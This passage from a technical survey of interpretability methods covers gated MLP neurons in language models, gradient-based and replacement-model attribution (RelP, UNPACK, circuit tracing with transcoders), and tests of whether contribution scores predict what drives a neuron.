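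Two read vectors at right angles can still respond to the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and found several examples. They suggest that it makes a neuron more selective, because the neuron responds strongly and positively only when both checks succeed. If a single component writes (2, 3) to a neuron with these read vectors, it supplies a gate sum of 2 and another sum of 3, so the half rule gives it the whole activation of 5.28. The two sums can therefore come from the same component even when the read vectors are at right angles.

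Gerstner and Schütze also compared each neuron's read vectors with its write vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons write roughly along a direction they read, or opposite to it, and in some early-middle layers about half do. In more than 80% of these neurons, the write vector resembles the read vector for U, while the gate reads something else. Such a neuron strengthens what it reads from the stream, but only if the gate's condition holds. Neurons that weaken what they read appear mostly in late layers, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 found them mostly in early layers. Findings about ungated neurons may therefore not apply to newer models. These results come from weights alone, and Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested the proposed roles by disabling neurons.

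Tools built for ungated neurons can also mislead when applied to gated ones, because they typically show the texts with the highest activations. In a gated neuron, a positive activation can come from two positive sums or two negative ones, and a negative activation comes from one positive and one negative sum, where either sum can be the negative one. The sign of the activation is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the read vector for U and the write vector changes the sign of every activation but leaves what the neuron adds to the stream unchanged.

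*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows the strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations separately. The main example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose write vector promotes the word "again". Its gate is positive and the other sum negative in 67.7% of cases, often before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead". This is surprising because both of its read vectors point roughly away from "again", which would suggest that the two sums usually have the same sign.

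The clearest pattern appears when both sums are negative, which happens 17.3% of the time. The strongest examples are mostly places where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once", and the neuron makes that word more likely. These activations reach only 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 for other combinations, so a list of the neuron's highest and lowest activations would leave them out. They depend on the dip in SiLU, which never goes below about −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate requires the other sum to be −5.7 or lower. A small activation can therefore come from a large sum, which a researcher would find only by splitting the two sums separately.

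## Tracing contributions back through several layers

The contributions to a neuron show which earlier neurons helped to activate it, but not what activated those neurons. A researcher can find out by splitting the earlier neurons' pre-activations in the same way, layer by layer, back to the embeddings, but the number of paths grows quickly. Keeping only the ten largest contributors at each step gives 100,000 paths after five steps. Researchers therefore usually trace contributions with software that computes gradients through a simplified version of the model.

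### The replacement model

This simplified version is called a replacement model. It computes exactly the same numbers as the original on the current text, but treats some of them as constants when calculating gradients. The table gives the rules that Arora and colleagues use for Llama, together with the matching rule for GELU from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

| Operation | Held constant | Free to vary |
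|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The scale | The stream |
| Attention | The attention pattern | The vectors the head reads |
| SiLU, x × σ(x) | σ(x) | x |
| GELU, x × Φ(x) | Φ(x) | x |

Φ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, like the sigmoid σ. With Φ(x) frozen, each neuron's activation is a fixed fraction of its pre-activation. At a pre-activation of 1.5, the fraction is 0.93, so the activation is 1.40. *DecompX* uses the same ratio to divide activations among tokens. Gated neurons also multiply two sums, and the half rule described earlier keeps this product from doubling the credit.

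A model without gates is linear, so the gradient is the same however far an input moves, and multiplying it by an activation gives a contribution. For two neurons at the same position, the direct part of the gradient is (ŵ · v) / s, and multiplying this by the earlier neuron's activation gives the same contribution formula as before. The gradient also adds up every route through attention heads, including chains in which one head copies information to a position and a later head copies it onwards. A single backward pass from the target neuron scores every earlier neuron at every position.

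Attention patterns do not have to be frozen. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* also works backwards from a target in one pass, but it divides a head's credit between the inputs that supplied its values and the inputs that determined its queries and keys, using weights that add up to one. It divides a gated neuron's credit between the two sums in the same way, so the half rule is the special case of equal weights. Because the method approximates the softmax, the credit does not add up exactly. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it identified important input tokens better than DePass on three datasets. The two methods also treat MLP layers differently, so the comparison does not show that following queries and keys caused the improvement.

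### Direct and total effects

A gradient between two neurons can include or exclude paths through other neurons. Blocking gradients at every MLP layer between the two gives the earlier neuron's direct effect on the later one, while letting them through gives its total effect in the replacement model.

Suppose neuron S has an activation of 2. Each unit of its activation adds 0.5 to the pre-activation of a target neuron T and 1 to the pre-activation of an intermediate neuron M. Each unit of M's activation subtracts 0.4 from T's pre-activation. All three are ReLU neurons, and the normalisation scales are frozen. The two columns differ only in what M receives from the rest of the model.

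| | M well above its threshold | M close to its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of S to M | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else M receives | 2 | −1 |
| Activation of M | 4 | 1 |
| Contribution of M to T | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Direct effect of S on T | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect of S on T, from the gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Actual fall in T if S is removed | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With gradients blocked at M, S gets only its direct contribution of 1. If gradients can flow through M, S also gets −0.8 for its effect through M, for a total of 0.2. In the first column, T would fall by exactly 0.2 without S. In the second, T would fall by more than 0.2, because removing S switches M off and M cannot fall below zero. The direct contribution doesn't have this problem because it doesn't pass through another neuron's threshold.

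Only direct effects add up to T's pre-activation. In the first column, adding S's total effect of 0.2 to M's contribution of −1.6 would count the −0.8 twice. Explaining one pre-activation therefore requires direct effects, while total effects are more useful for finding early neurons that matter mainly through later ones.

### How accurate the estimates are

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method for tracing a classifier's decision back to its input. Their method, RelP, is attribution patching with the replacement model's gradient instead of the ordinary one. It multiplies that gradient by the difference between a component's outputs on two prompts.

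Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair is similar to "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", and the second swaps the names. They replaced each component's output with its value from the second prompt and measured how the gap between the two names' scores changed. The table gives the correlation between these measured changes and each method's estimates.

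| Model | MLP outputs, ordinary gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, ordinary gradient | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The jump for GPT-2 Large is not typical. In Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary gradient already gave good estimates, and in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's estimates were mediocre. The improvement is usually largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Small, much of it comes from the first MLP layer, which acts almost as an extension of the embedding. Nanda had already found straight-line estimates unreliable there.

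RelP's rules include freezing attention patterns, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use that rule in this test, so the gains come from the treatment of normalisation and the MLP layers. The test also covers only whole layers' outputs on one simple task, so it provides little evidence about individual neurons. The advantage can disappear for large components. On a benchmark for locating the important heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and the best method that uses ordinary gradients, compared with 0.74 for random guessing.

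### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual MLP neurons. In their subject-verb tests, Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence patterns, with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the replacement model's gradient of the difference between the two verbs' scores.

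They then kept the neurons with the highest average scores, set all the others to their average activations and ran the original model on 40 new pairs. If m is the average gap between the two verbs' scores, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the whole preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, to see whether the rest of the model could still do the task. The circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier did nearly perfectly on both tests.

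Each neuron counts separately at each token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a text of six tokens has about 2.75 million candidates, and 200 is fewer than one in 10,000 of them. But the attention heads still work normally, and the neurons set to their averages still supply whatever the averaged sentences have in common. The 200 neurons are enough to decide between a singular and a plural verb, which is only a small part of what the model needs to continue the sentence.

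The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" also shows how information moves through the layers. At "secretaries" and "near", the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the middle layers, including one in layer 17 (counting from 0) that responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, they are mostly in the last few layers.

Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP, and still required more neurons to reach the same faithfulness. With RelP, neurons did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. The researchers also found small neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

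Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about neurons. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, they found that about 100 autoencoder features explained most of the model's performance on similar sentences, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Part of the difference is probably due to how "neuron" is defined. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as "neurons", and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the procedure of one of them. The models also differ in size by a factor of more than 100.

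### Testing the connections

A list of important neurons does not show which of them drive which others. To find out, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scored the connections between them. For each pair, they first used the replacement model to work out how much of the later neuron's activation came from the earlier one. They then converted this into a share of the model's output:

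flow = (contribution to the later neuron / its activation) × the later neuron's own score

For example, if an earlier neuron contributes 2 of the 5 units of a later neuron's activation, and the later neuron has a score of 1.5, the flow between them is 2/5 × 1.5 = 0.6.

The paper compared integrated gradients, RelP with the intermediate MLP layers left open, and RelP with those layers blocked. The blocked version, which measures direct effects, did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with what the paper calls 10% of the candidate connections. Leaving the layers open probably does worse because it credits a pair of neurons with influence that passes through other neurons, whose own connections are also candidates.

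The paper's figures for the number of connections are inconsistent. It gives up to 500,000 candidates, which is right for 1,000 neurons if each pair can be connected in only one direction. It gives the number kept as about 100,000, which would be 20% of the candidates, not the stated 10%. The 10% would be correct if the candidates included both directions for every pair, about a million in total, but an earlier neuron cannot receive input from a later one. The circuit has an average of 50 connections per starting neuron if the 10% is right, or 100 if the 100,000 is right. Either is too many for a person to read.

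The test also doesn't show that each connection has the strength the method assigned to it. As the paper describes it, a neuron drops out of the circuit when it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing connections, and the evaluation then sets the dropped neurons to their averages. Individual connections between the surviving neurons seem to stay intact, so the result shows only that the strongest connections lead to the right neurons.

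### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing the intermediate step. They traced the combined score of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that supplied at least 0.5% of it. Because there was no comparison prompt, they measured each contribution against a baseline of zero.

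This left 257 neurons. From these, the researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed most meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Example of a neuron's description |
|---|---|
| Capital | Washington, D.C. |
| State | Statehood |
| Dallas | Primarily Houston |
| Texas | (no description given) |
| Say a capital | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un" |

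They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for all six groups except "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capital of a different state, as expected if those neurons carry the intermediate step. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

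This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer in the expected way. It is weaker evidence for the chain, because the researchers measured only the model's output. One could test whether the Dallas neurons drive the Texas neurons by suppressing the Dallas neurons and measuring the Texas neurons' pre-activations. The 23 neurons are also only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions fitted.

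Arora and colleagues removed another 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every circuit they traced and at many token positions. Subtracting each contribution's average over a dataset, instead of measuring from zero, would probably have removed most of these neurons' influence without a list of exceptions.

The automatic descriptions can hide what a neuron does. On 10,000 addition problems, the researchers looked for neurons whose contribution to the output depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron in layer 28 almost always contributed more when the sum ended in 7. Its description mentions years and American presidents, and only the examples of years ending in 7 hint at its role in arithmetic.

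### Graphs of learned features

The same kind of tracing works with the features of a transcoder, the trained imitation of an MLP layer described earlier. Dunefsky and colleagues start from an active feature, keep only the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeat this for each of those.

The researchers tested the method by trying to work out what a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small responds to without looking at any text that activates it. On one hidden text, the trace led back to features for semicolons at the current position, years one token earlier, surnames two tokens earlier and an opening bracket six tokens earlier. They guessed that the layer 8 feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The texts that activated it most confirmed this, and included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

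Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. For each prompt, the researchers froze the attention patterns and normalisation scales and drew an attribution graph, which links active features back to the input tokens.

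Each connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight that covers all the direct routes between the two features. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming connections:

pre-activation of t = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ

This is the same sum as for a neuron, with features in place of earlier neurons. An active feature's activation equals its pre-activation, unlike a gated neuron's in Llama, so the sum also explains the activation and no half rule is needed.

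The additive form also explains why some calculations need more than one step. Suppose a feature should fire whenever two numbers add up to 5. If its pre-activation is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, then

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also mistakenly fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses intermediate features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Later features combine these into the sum. The same limit applies to an ordinary neuron, though a gated neuron can partly avoid it by multiplying two sums.

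On "36+59=", the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the 6, the other features on the last-digit path weakened, while those for the approximate size hardly changed. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if both last digits were 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have been 92. Unlike the steering in the Dallas example, this experiment measured the effect on later units as well as on the answer.

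### Measuring influence along many paths

Even for short prompts, an attribution graph can have millions of connections. To decide which features to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the connections and rescale those entering each feature so that they add up to one. With the results in a matrix A, the influence of every feature on every other along paths of all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

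where I is the identity matrix, A covers single steps, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on.

This method gives a different result from the total effect in the first column of the example with S, M and T. Suppose T receives 1 from S, −1.6 from M and 2.4 from everything else. Ignoring signs, S supplies 20% of T's input and M supplies 32%. Half of M's input comes from S, so the influence of S on T is 0.20 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.36. Removing S would lower T's pre-activation by only 0.2, from 1.8 to 1.6, because its direct effect and its effect through M nearly cancel. Ignoring signs keeps features like S in the graph, which is useful for understanding a mechanism but misleading for predicting what happens when a feature is removed.

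Removing the least influential features usually makes a graph ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the influence scores predict effects in the original model by removing features one at a time and measuring the relative change in later features. The rank correlation with the influence scores was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but a less reliable guide to how much. One layer after a change, the original model and the frozen one shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, which they suspect is due to the frozen normalisation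 scale. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so these figures leave out any change in where the heads attend.

### Neurons or learned features

The clearest advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model. A transcoder only imitates the MLP layers, and its mistakes enter the graph as error nodes. These contribute to later features but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In Haiku, the largest cross-layer transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace why the model refused.

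A feature graph can also be wrong without showing any error. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders replaced the chain with features in layer 1. This second graph is much easier to read, but it is misleading if the model actually builds up the information over several layers. Tracing neurons avoids this problem and requires no extra training, so researchers can do it on any version of a model, including the many checkpoints saved during training.

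The case for features is that people can understand them more easily. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on automated tests of interpretability. Features also give shorter explanations. In GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues studied how the second-to-last MLP layer helps to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. The features never recovered all of it, though, and adding the 24th made the results sharply worse.

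These comparisons may understate what neurons can do. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, which removes many small contributions that the model uses. Arora and colleagues argue that a fairer test would keep the tracing method the same and replace the features with the original neurons. Their own comparison is closer to this, but it uses autoencoder features instead of cross-layer transcoders. They concede that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, a problem they later try to solve with an automated system called ADAG.

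Virtual weights stay the same across inputs, whether they connect neurons or features. This consistency is sometimes cited as another advantage of features, but it favors them only if both ends of the connection have a clear meaning, so that the fixed weight expresses a general rule.

Even then, interference makes many of the fixed weights misleading. For a feature that promotes the names of games, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights led to unrelated features. They got a more sensible list by adjusting each weight V for how often the two features are active together:

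adjusted weight = V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features. The adjustment has its own bias. It can push very small weights to the top of the list, and it hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably keeps another one silent is never active at the same time.

Features can also be too specific to express general rules. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features.

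The scoring method may matter as much as the choice of units. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores instead of calculating them from a gradient. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others with their values from a comparison prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. It works with heads, neurons and autoencoder features. On a public benchmark it scored 5.6, while the next best method scored 1.95.

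The size of that lead is hard to interpret. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that many circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. On a second measure, which rewards small circuits that still give the right answer, the method beat integrated gradients for only some types of component. *Matryoshka Attribution* also reports that weak gradient methods rank attention heads much as the learned scores do but go wrong on MLP layers, which they rank quite differently. This fits the poor results of ordinary gradients on MLP outputs in the RelP tests. The learned scores give only an order of importance, so they can help to choose which neurons to examine but cannot replace contributions that add up to a pre-activation.

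## Do the contributions predict what drives a neuron?

The contributions always sum to the neuron's pre-activation, so a correct sum isn't evidence that they predict anything. To test whether they do, researchers have to change something or use new text, then compare the result with what they expected from the contributions. They do this in three ways, to answer different questions.

### Three tests

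One test is to subtract a single component's vector from the target's input and leave everything else unchanged. For a single neuron's pre-activation, this tests almost nothing, because the resulting change can differ from the contribution only through the normalisation scale. The test is more informative when researchers measure something further along, such as the model's loss, or remove the component altogether and let later components' outputs change.

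Another test is to alter the text, for example by blanking out a word, and run the model again. Every component's output can then change, and attention can move to other positions. A word that contributes 1.3 to a neuron may not matter if a synonym would have contributed just as much.

The third test is to predict which new texts make the neuron fire. Researchers use the contributions to work out what the neuron responds to, then check this on texts they didn't use in the analysis. This test comes closest to what people usually mean by knowing what drives a neuron.

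Much of the evidence in earlier sections concerns the model's output, not the neuron:

| Study | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Removed one head | Probability of a token |
| Hong and colleagues | Masked input tokens | Probability of the answer |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Removed one head | Activations of selected neurons |
| *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* | Set low-scoring inputs to their averages | The neuron's own pre-activation |
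| Gibson | Applied a formula to new texts | Six heads' part of the pre-activation |

Only the last three looked at the target neuron, and none of them compared each component's contribution with the measured effect of removing it. Few studies test a neuron's own activation, and this comparison seems not to have been done for transformers.

*FlyHack* (2026) does something close to this in another kind of network, a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. It removes each connection in turn and compares the effects with estimates from two gradient-based methods, one of which is integrated gradients. Both methods ranked the important connections highly whether the removed connection was replaced by zero, by an average or by its value on another input. The sizes of the estimated effects were meaningful only for the replacement that the method assumed. With averages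 as the replacement, the two methods also gave low ranks to 127 and 72 of the connections whose removal had the largest effects, and about half of these were inhibitory. If the same holds in transformers, a ranking of contributors is most likely to miss the components that suppress a neuron.

Some researchers therefore use contributions only to choose what to test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by the dot product of their output with the direction that separates two answers, then removes the top heads and measures the resulting change. It does not assume that the heads' scores add up to that change.

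### UNPACK: contributions to whole layers

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports the largest comparison of contributions with removal effects in language models. Its method, UNPACK, freezes attention patterns, activations and normalisation scales, and traces credit backwards from a prediction or any component inside the model. It needs one ordinary run of the model and no gradients.

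To measure how strongly a component feeds an MLP layer, UNPACK takes the component's contribution to every neuron in the layer and combines them:

score = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

where cᵢ is the contribution to neuron i. If a layer had two neurons and a head contributed 3 to one and −4 to the other, the score would be 5. Squaring removes the signs, so the score shows how much the component moves the layer's pre-activations but not in which direction. For a later attention head, UNPACK instead measures how unevenly the component changes the attention scores across positions, because softmax ignores a change that is the same everywhere.

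Chen and colleagues computed these scores on 1,000 sentences from the Pile and added them up over all later layers. They then subtracted a component's vector from the input to every later MLP layer, leaving the input to the attention layers unchanged. In a separate run, they subtracted it only from the input to the later attention layers. After each subtraction, they measured how much the model's perplexity rose on 200 other sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a large rise means the model relied on the link between the component and those layers.

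In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia they tested 156 components. The rank correlation between score and damage, calculated within each layer and then averaged, was 0.86 for the attention links and 0.90 for the MLP links. The results were similar at other sizes:

| Pythia model | Components tested | Attention links | MLP links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
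| 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Comparing components within a layer is stricter than pooling layers, because an early component feeds more later layers than a late one, which raises both its score and the damage. Pooling all layers of the largest model gives 0.76 and 0.87.

The design makes these high correlations easier to reach. Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, so each within-layer correlation comes from about five well-separated points. The components also include both whole MLP layers and single heads, and part of the ranking may reflect that an MLP layer writes a longer vector than a head. A component that writes a long vector will contribute a lot to most neurons, whatever the vector's direction. Vector length alone might therefore predict the damage nearly as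 well, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

The test also provides little evidence about any one neuron. An MLP layer in this model has 16,384 neurons, and a head that drives only three of them would get a low score. Perplexity is an even less direct measure, since it reflects everything the model does with the text. The result supports using contributions to find the components that a model's MLP layers rely on most, but it is still an open question whether they work as well for finding the inputs that matter to a chosen neuron.

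UNPACK also divides credit among the input tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the resulting scores on 300 sentences for which GPT-2 Small confidently predicted a content word. They set the tokens' embeddings to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring tokens in one run and the lowest-scoring in another. If the scores are right, the probability of the predicted word should fall sooner in the first run. It did in every sentence, compared with 49% of sentences for a random order. An existing method that gives the same scores whatever word the model predicts did almost as well, with an average gap between the two runs of 0.084, compared with 0.085 for UNPACK. The test therefore separates good rankings from random ones, but it is not sensitive enough to show that the scores explain a particular prediction.

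### Components that contribute to everything

A component can contribute about the same amount on every text, like head A in the earlier baseline example. Chen and colleagues found a clear case of this in GPT-2 Small, using a task that Kevin Wang and colleagues had analysed in detail in 2023. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should output "Alice". Some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice. A group of later heads uses this information to suppress "Bob", so that the heads at the end of the chain copy "Alice".

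Wang and colleagues had established these links by replacing activations with their values from other prompts, but UNPACK recovered them without this step. When Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the heads at the end of each link, the expected type of head appeared among the inputs in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better.

They got these ranks after leaving out the first layer (layer 0). With its heads included, several of the expected heads slipped down the list, because layer-0 heads received high credit on every prompt. To see whether this credit had anything to do with the task, the researchers wrote matched control prompts in which no name occurs twice. A head that contributes because of the repetition should then lose its credit. The table shows four of the heads that feed the name-suppressing group, with their average share of the credit:

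| Head | Repeated name | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 11 | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Layer 1, head 8 | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| Layer 3, head 0 (detects repeated tokens) | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Layer 5, head 5 (induction head) | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The control column shows that the layer-0 head's contribution has nothing to do with the repetition, although the middle column alone would suggest that this head is the main cause. The two heads from the known circuit lose more than 90% of their contributions in the control. The layer-1 head behaves like the layer-0 head, so the problem isn't confined to the first layer.

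The same pattern held more generally. On the control prompts, the known heads in layers 2 to 6 became 30 to 70 percentage points less likely to appear among the inputs. The drop for other heads was at most 19 points, and layer-0 heads hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that layer-0 components act like a bias term.

These vectors are still important. In the Pythia models, cutting the embedding off from the later MLP layers raised perplexity by more than 1,000 at every size, far more than cutting off most other components. The model depends on these vectors for nearly everything, so they cannot explain anything specific. Ranking components by the effect of removing them would therefore mislead in the same way as ranking them by contribution, because both would put the bias-like component at the top.

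A control prompt is a closely matched baseline. Unlike a dataset average, it also cancels what a head does on all sentences about two people and a shop. However, the researcher has to know which property of the text to remove, and some tasks offer no such prompt. Chen and colleagues had no suitable control when they traced how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, so they could only leave out layer 0 by hand. This improved the median ranks of the known inputs from 4–10 to 2–4.

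### When a later component erases an earlier one

Two large contributions can also have little combined effect because they cancel. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components clear the residual stream by writing the opposite of what an earlier component wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head whose output is cleared this way in gelu-4l, a four-layer GPT-2-style model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

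They measured how much of a head's vector h is still present in the stream x at a later point with the ratio

(x · h) / (h · h)

which is 1 if the vector is fully present along its own direction and 0 if nothing of it is left. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2 it was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 90.7% of the vector.

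Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to the early head's output or writing in that direction for an unrelated reason. They subtracted the early head's output from what the six heads copy and ran the model again. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so most of the erasure is a response to what the early head wrote.

Anyone who splits a pre-activation in a later layer will find both the original vector and its removal among the contributions. Suppose the early head contributes 2 to a neuron in the last layer and the six erasing heads contribute −1.8. With the normalisation scale frozen, and assuming that the six heads do nothing else for this neuron, the effect of an experiment depends on what it removes:

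| Experiment | Change in the neuron's pre-activation |
|---|---|
| Cut only the early head's direct link to the neuron | −2 |
| Remove the early head and let later heads respond | −0.2 |
| Remove the six erasing heads | +1.8 |

All the contributions are correct, and cutting the link confirms the early head's contribution of 2. But the neuron's pre-activation would barely change if the early head had never written anything, because the erasing heads would have had nothing to erase. A neuron in layer 1 does depend on the full amount, because it reads the vector before the erasure.

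Janiak and colleagues measured the effect on the difference in output score between the model's two most likely next tokens. Output scores split into contributions in the same way as a pre-activation. The early head's contribution to this difference had a correlation of −0.70 with the contribution of the erasing heads' response. On average, the response took away about 61% of what the early head appeared to add.

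They then constructed prompts on which the early head's contribution is large but meaningless. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to the split, the early head favours "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced that head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its contribution stayed about the same, so it favoured "bottom" regardless of the text. When they did the same to the heads with the largest contributions on these prompts, those contributions changed drastically, as one would expect of heads that use the text.

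This head is therefore both bias-like and erased, and comparing it across prompts reveals the problem even if we don't know which heads erase it. Janiak and colleagues recommend such comparisons, along with experiments that replace activations. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure happens but not how often.

Large opposite contributions can occur without erasure. One head may supply evidence for a neuron's concept while another supplies independent evidence against it. If they contribute 3 and −3, removing either one changes the pre-activation by about 3. Erasure can produce the same list of contributions, so telling the two cases apart takes a second run of the model with the positive contribution removed. If the negative contribution then disappears, the ranking is more accurate when the two are added together first.

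Cancellation also causes the enormous shares, described earlier, that linear rules for dividing credit can produce. To prevent them, UNPACK never divides a contribution by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute values, so contributions of 10 and −9.9 get shares of about 0.63 and −0.62. The shares then no longer add up to one. Without the limit, the method's token scores passed the test on 53% of 15 sentences, no better than chance. With any limit of 20% or more, they passed on all 15.

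### Splitting the neuron's weights

The decomposition so far splits the neuron's input. We can also split the read vector to see, before looking at any text, what kinds of input could make the neuron fire. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) does this with a method called ROTATE and tests it on the neurons' own activations.

ROTATE compares a neuron's read vector with the vector that the model's output matrix holds for each token in the vocabulary. For most neurons the resulting dot products look like random noise, because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. The method searches for a nearby vector whose dot products are close to zero for most tokens and very large for a few. It measures this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. The search maximises

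λ × log(1 + kurtosis) + cosine similarity to the read vector

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The second term keeps the result tied to the neuron. The researchers call the vector a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then hides the tokens that dominated it and searches again, 50 times for each read vector.

The channels reveal tokens that one would not find by looking at the neuron's weights directly. In a sample from Gemma 2 2B, 97% of the channels' top tokens were not among the 200 tokens that best matched the whole read vector.

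Avrahamy and colleagues removed channels to test whether they control the neuron. They sampled 100 gated neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3.1 8B, and worked with the gate's read vector. For each neuron, they collected the 1,000 inputs that activated it most from two million tokens of text, and matched each input with the channel with the largest dot product with the stream. Then they subtracted one channel from the read vector and recomputed the activation.

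Removing the matched channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. This is one of the few direct tests on a neuron's own activation, and it supports the idea that one neuron fires for separate reasons on different texts.

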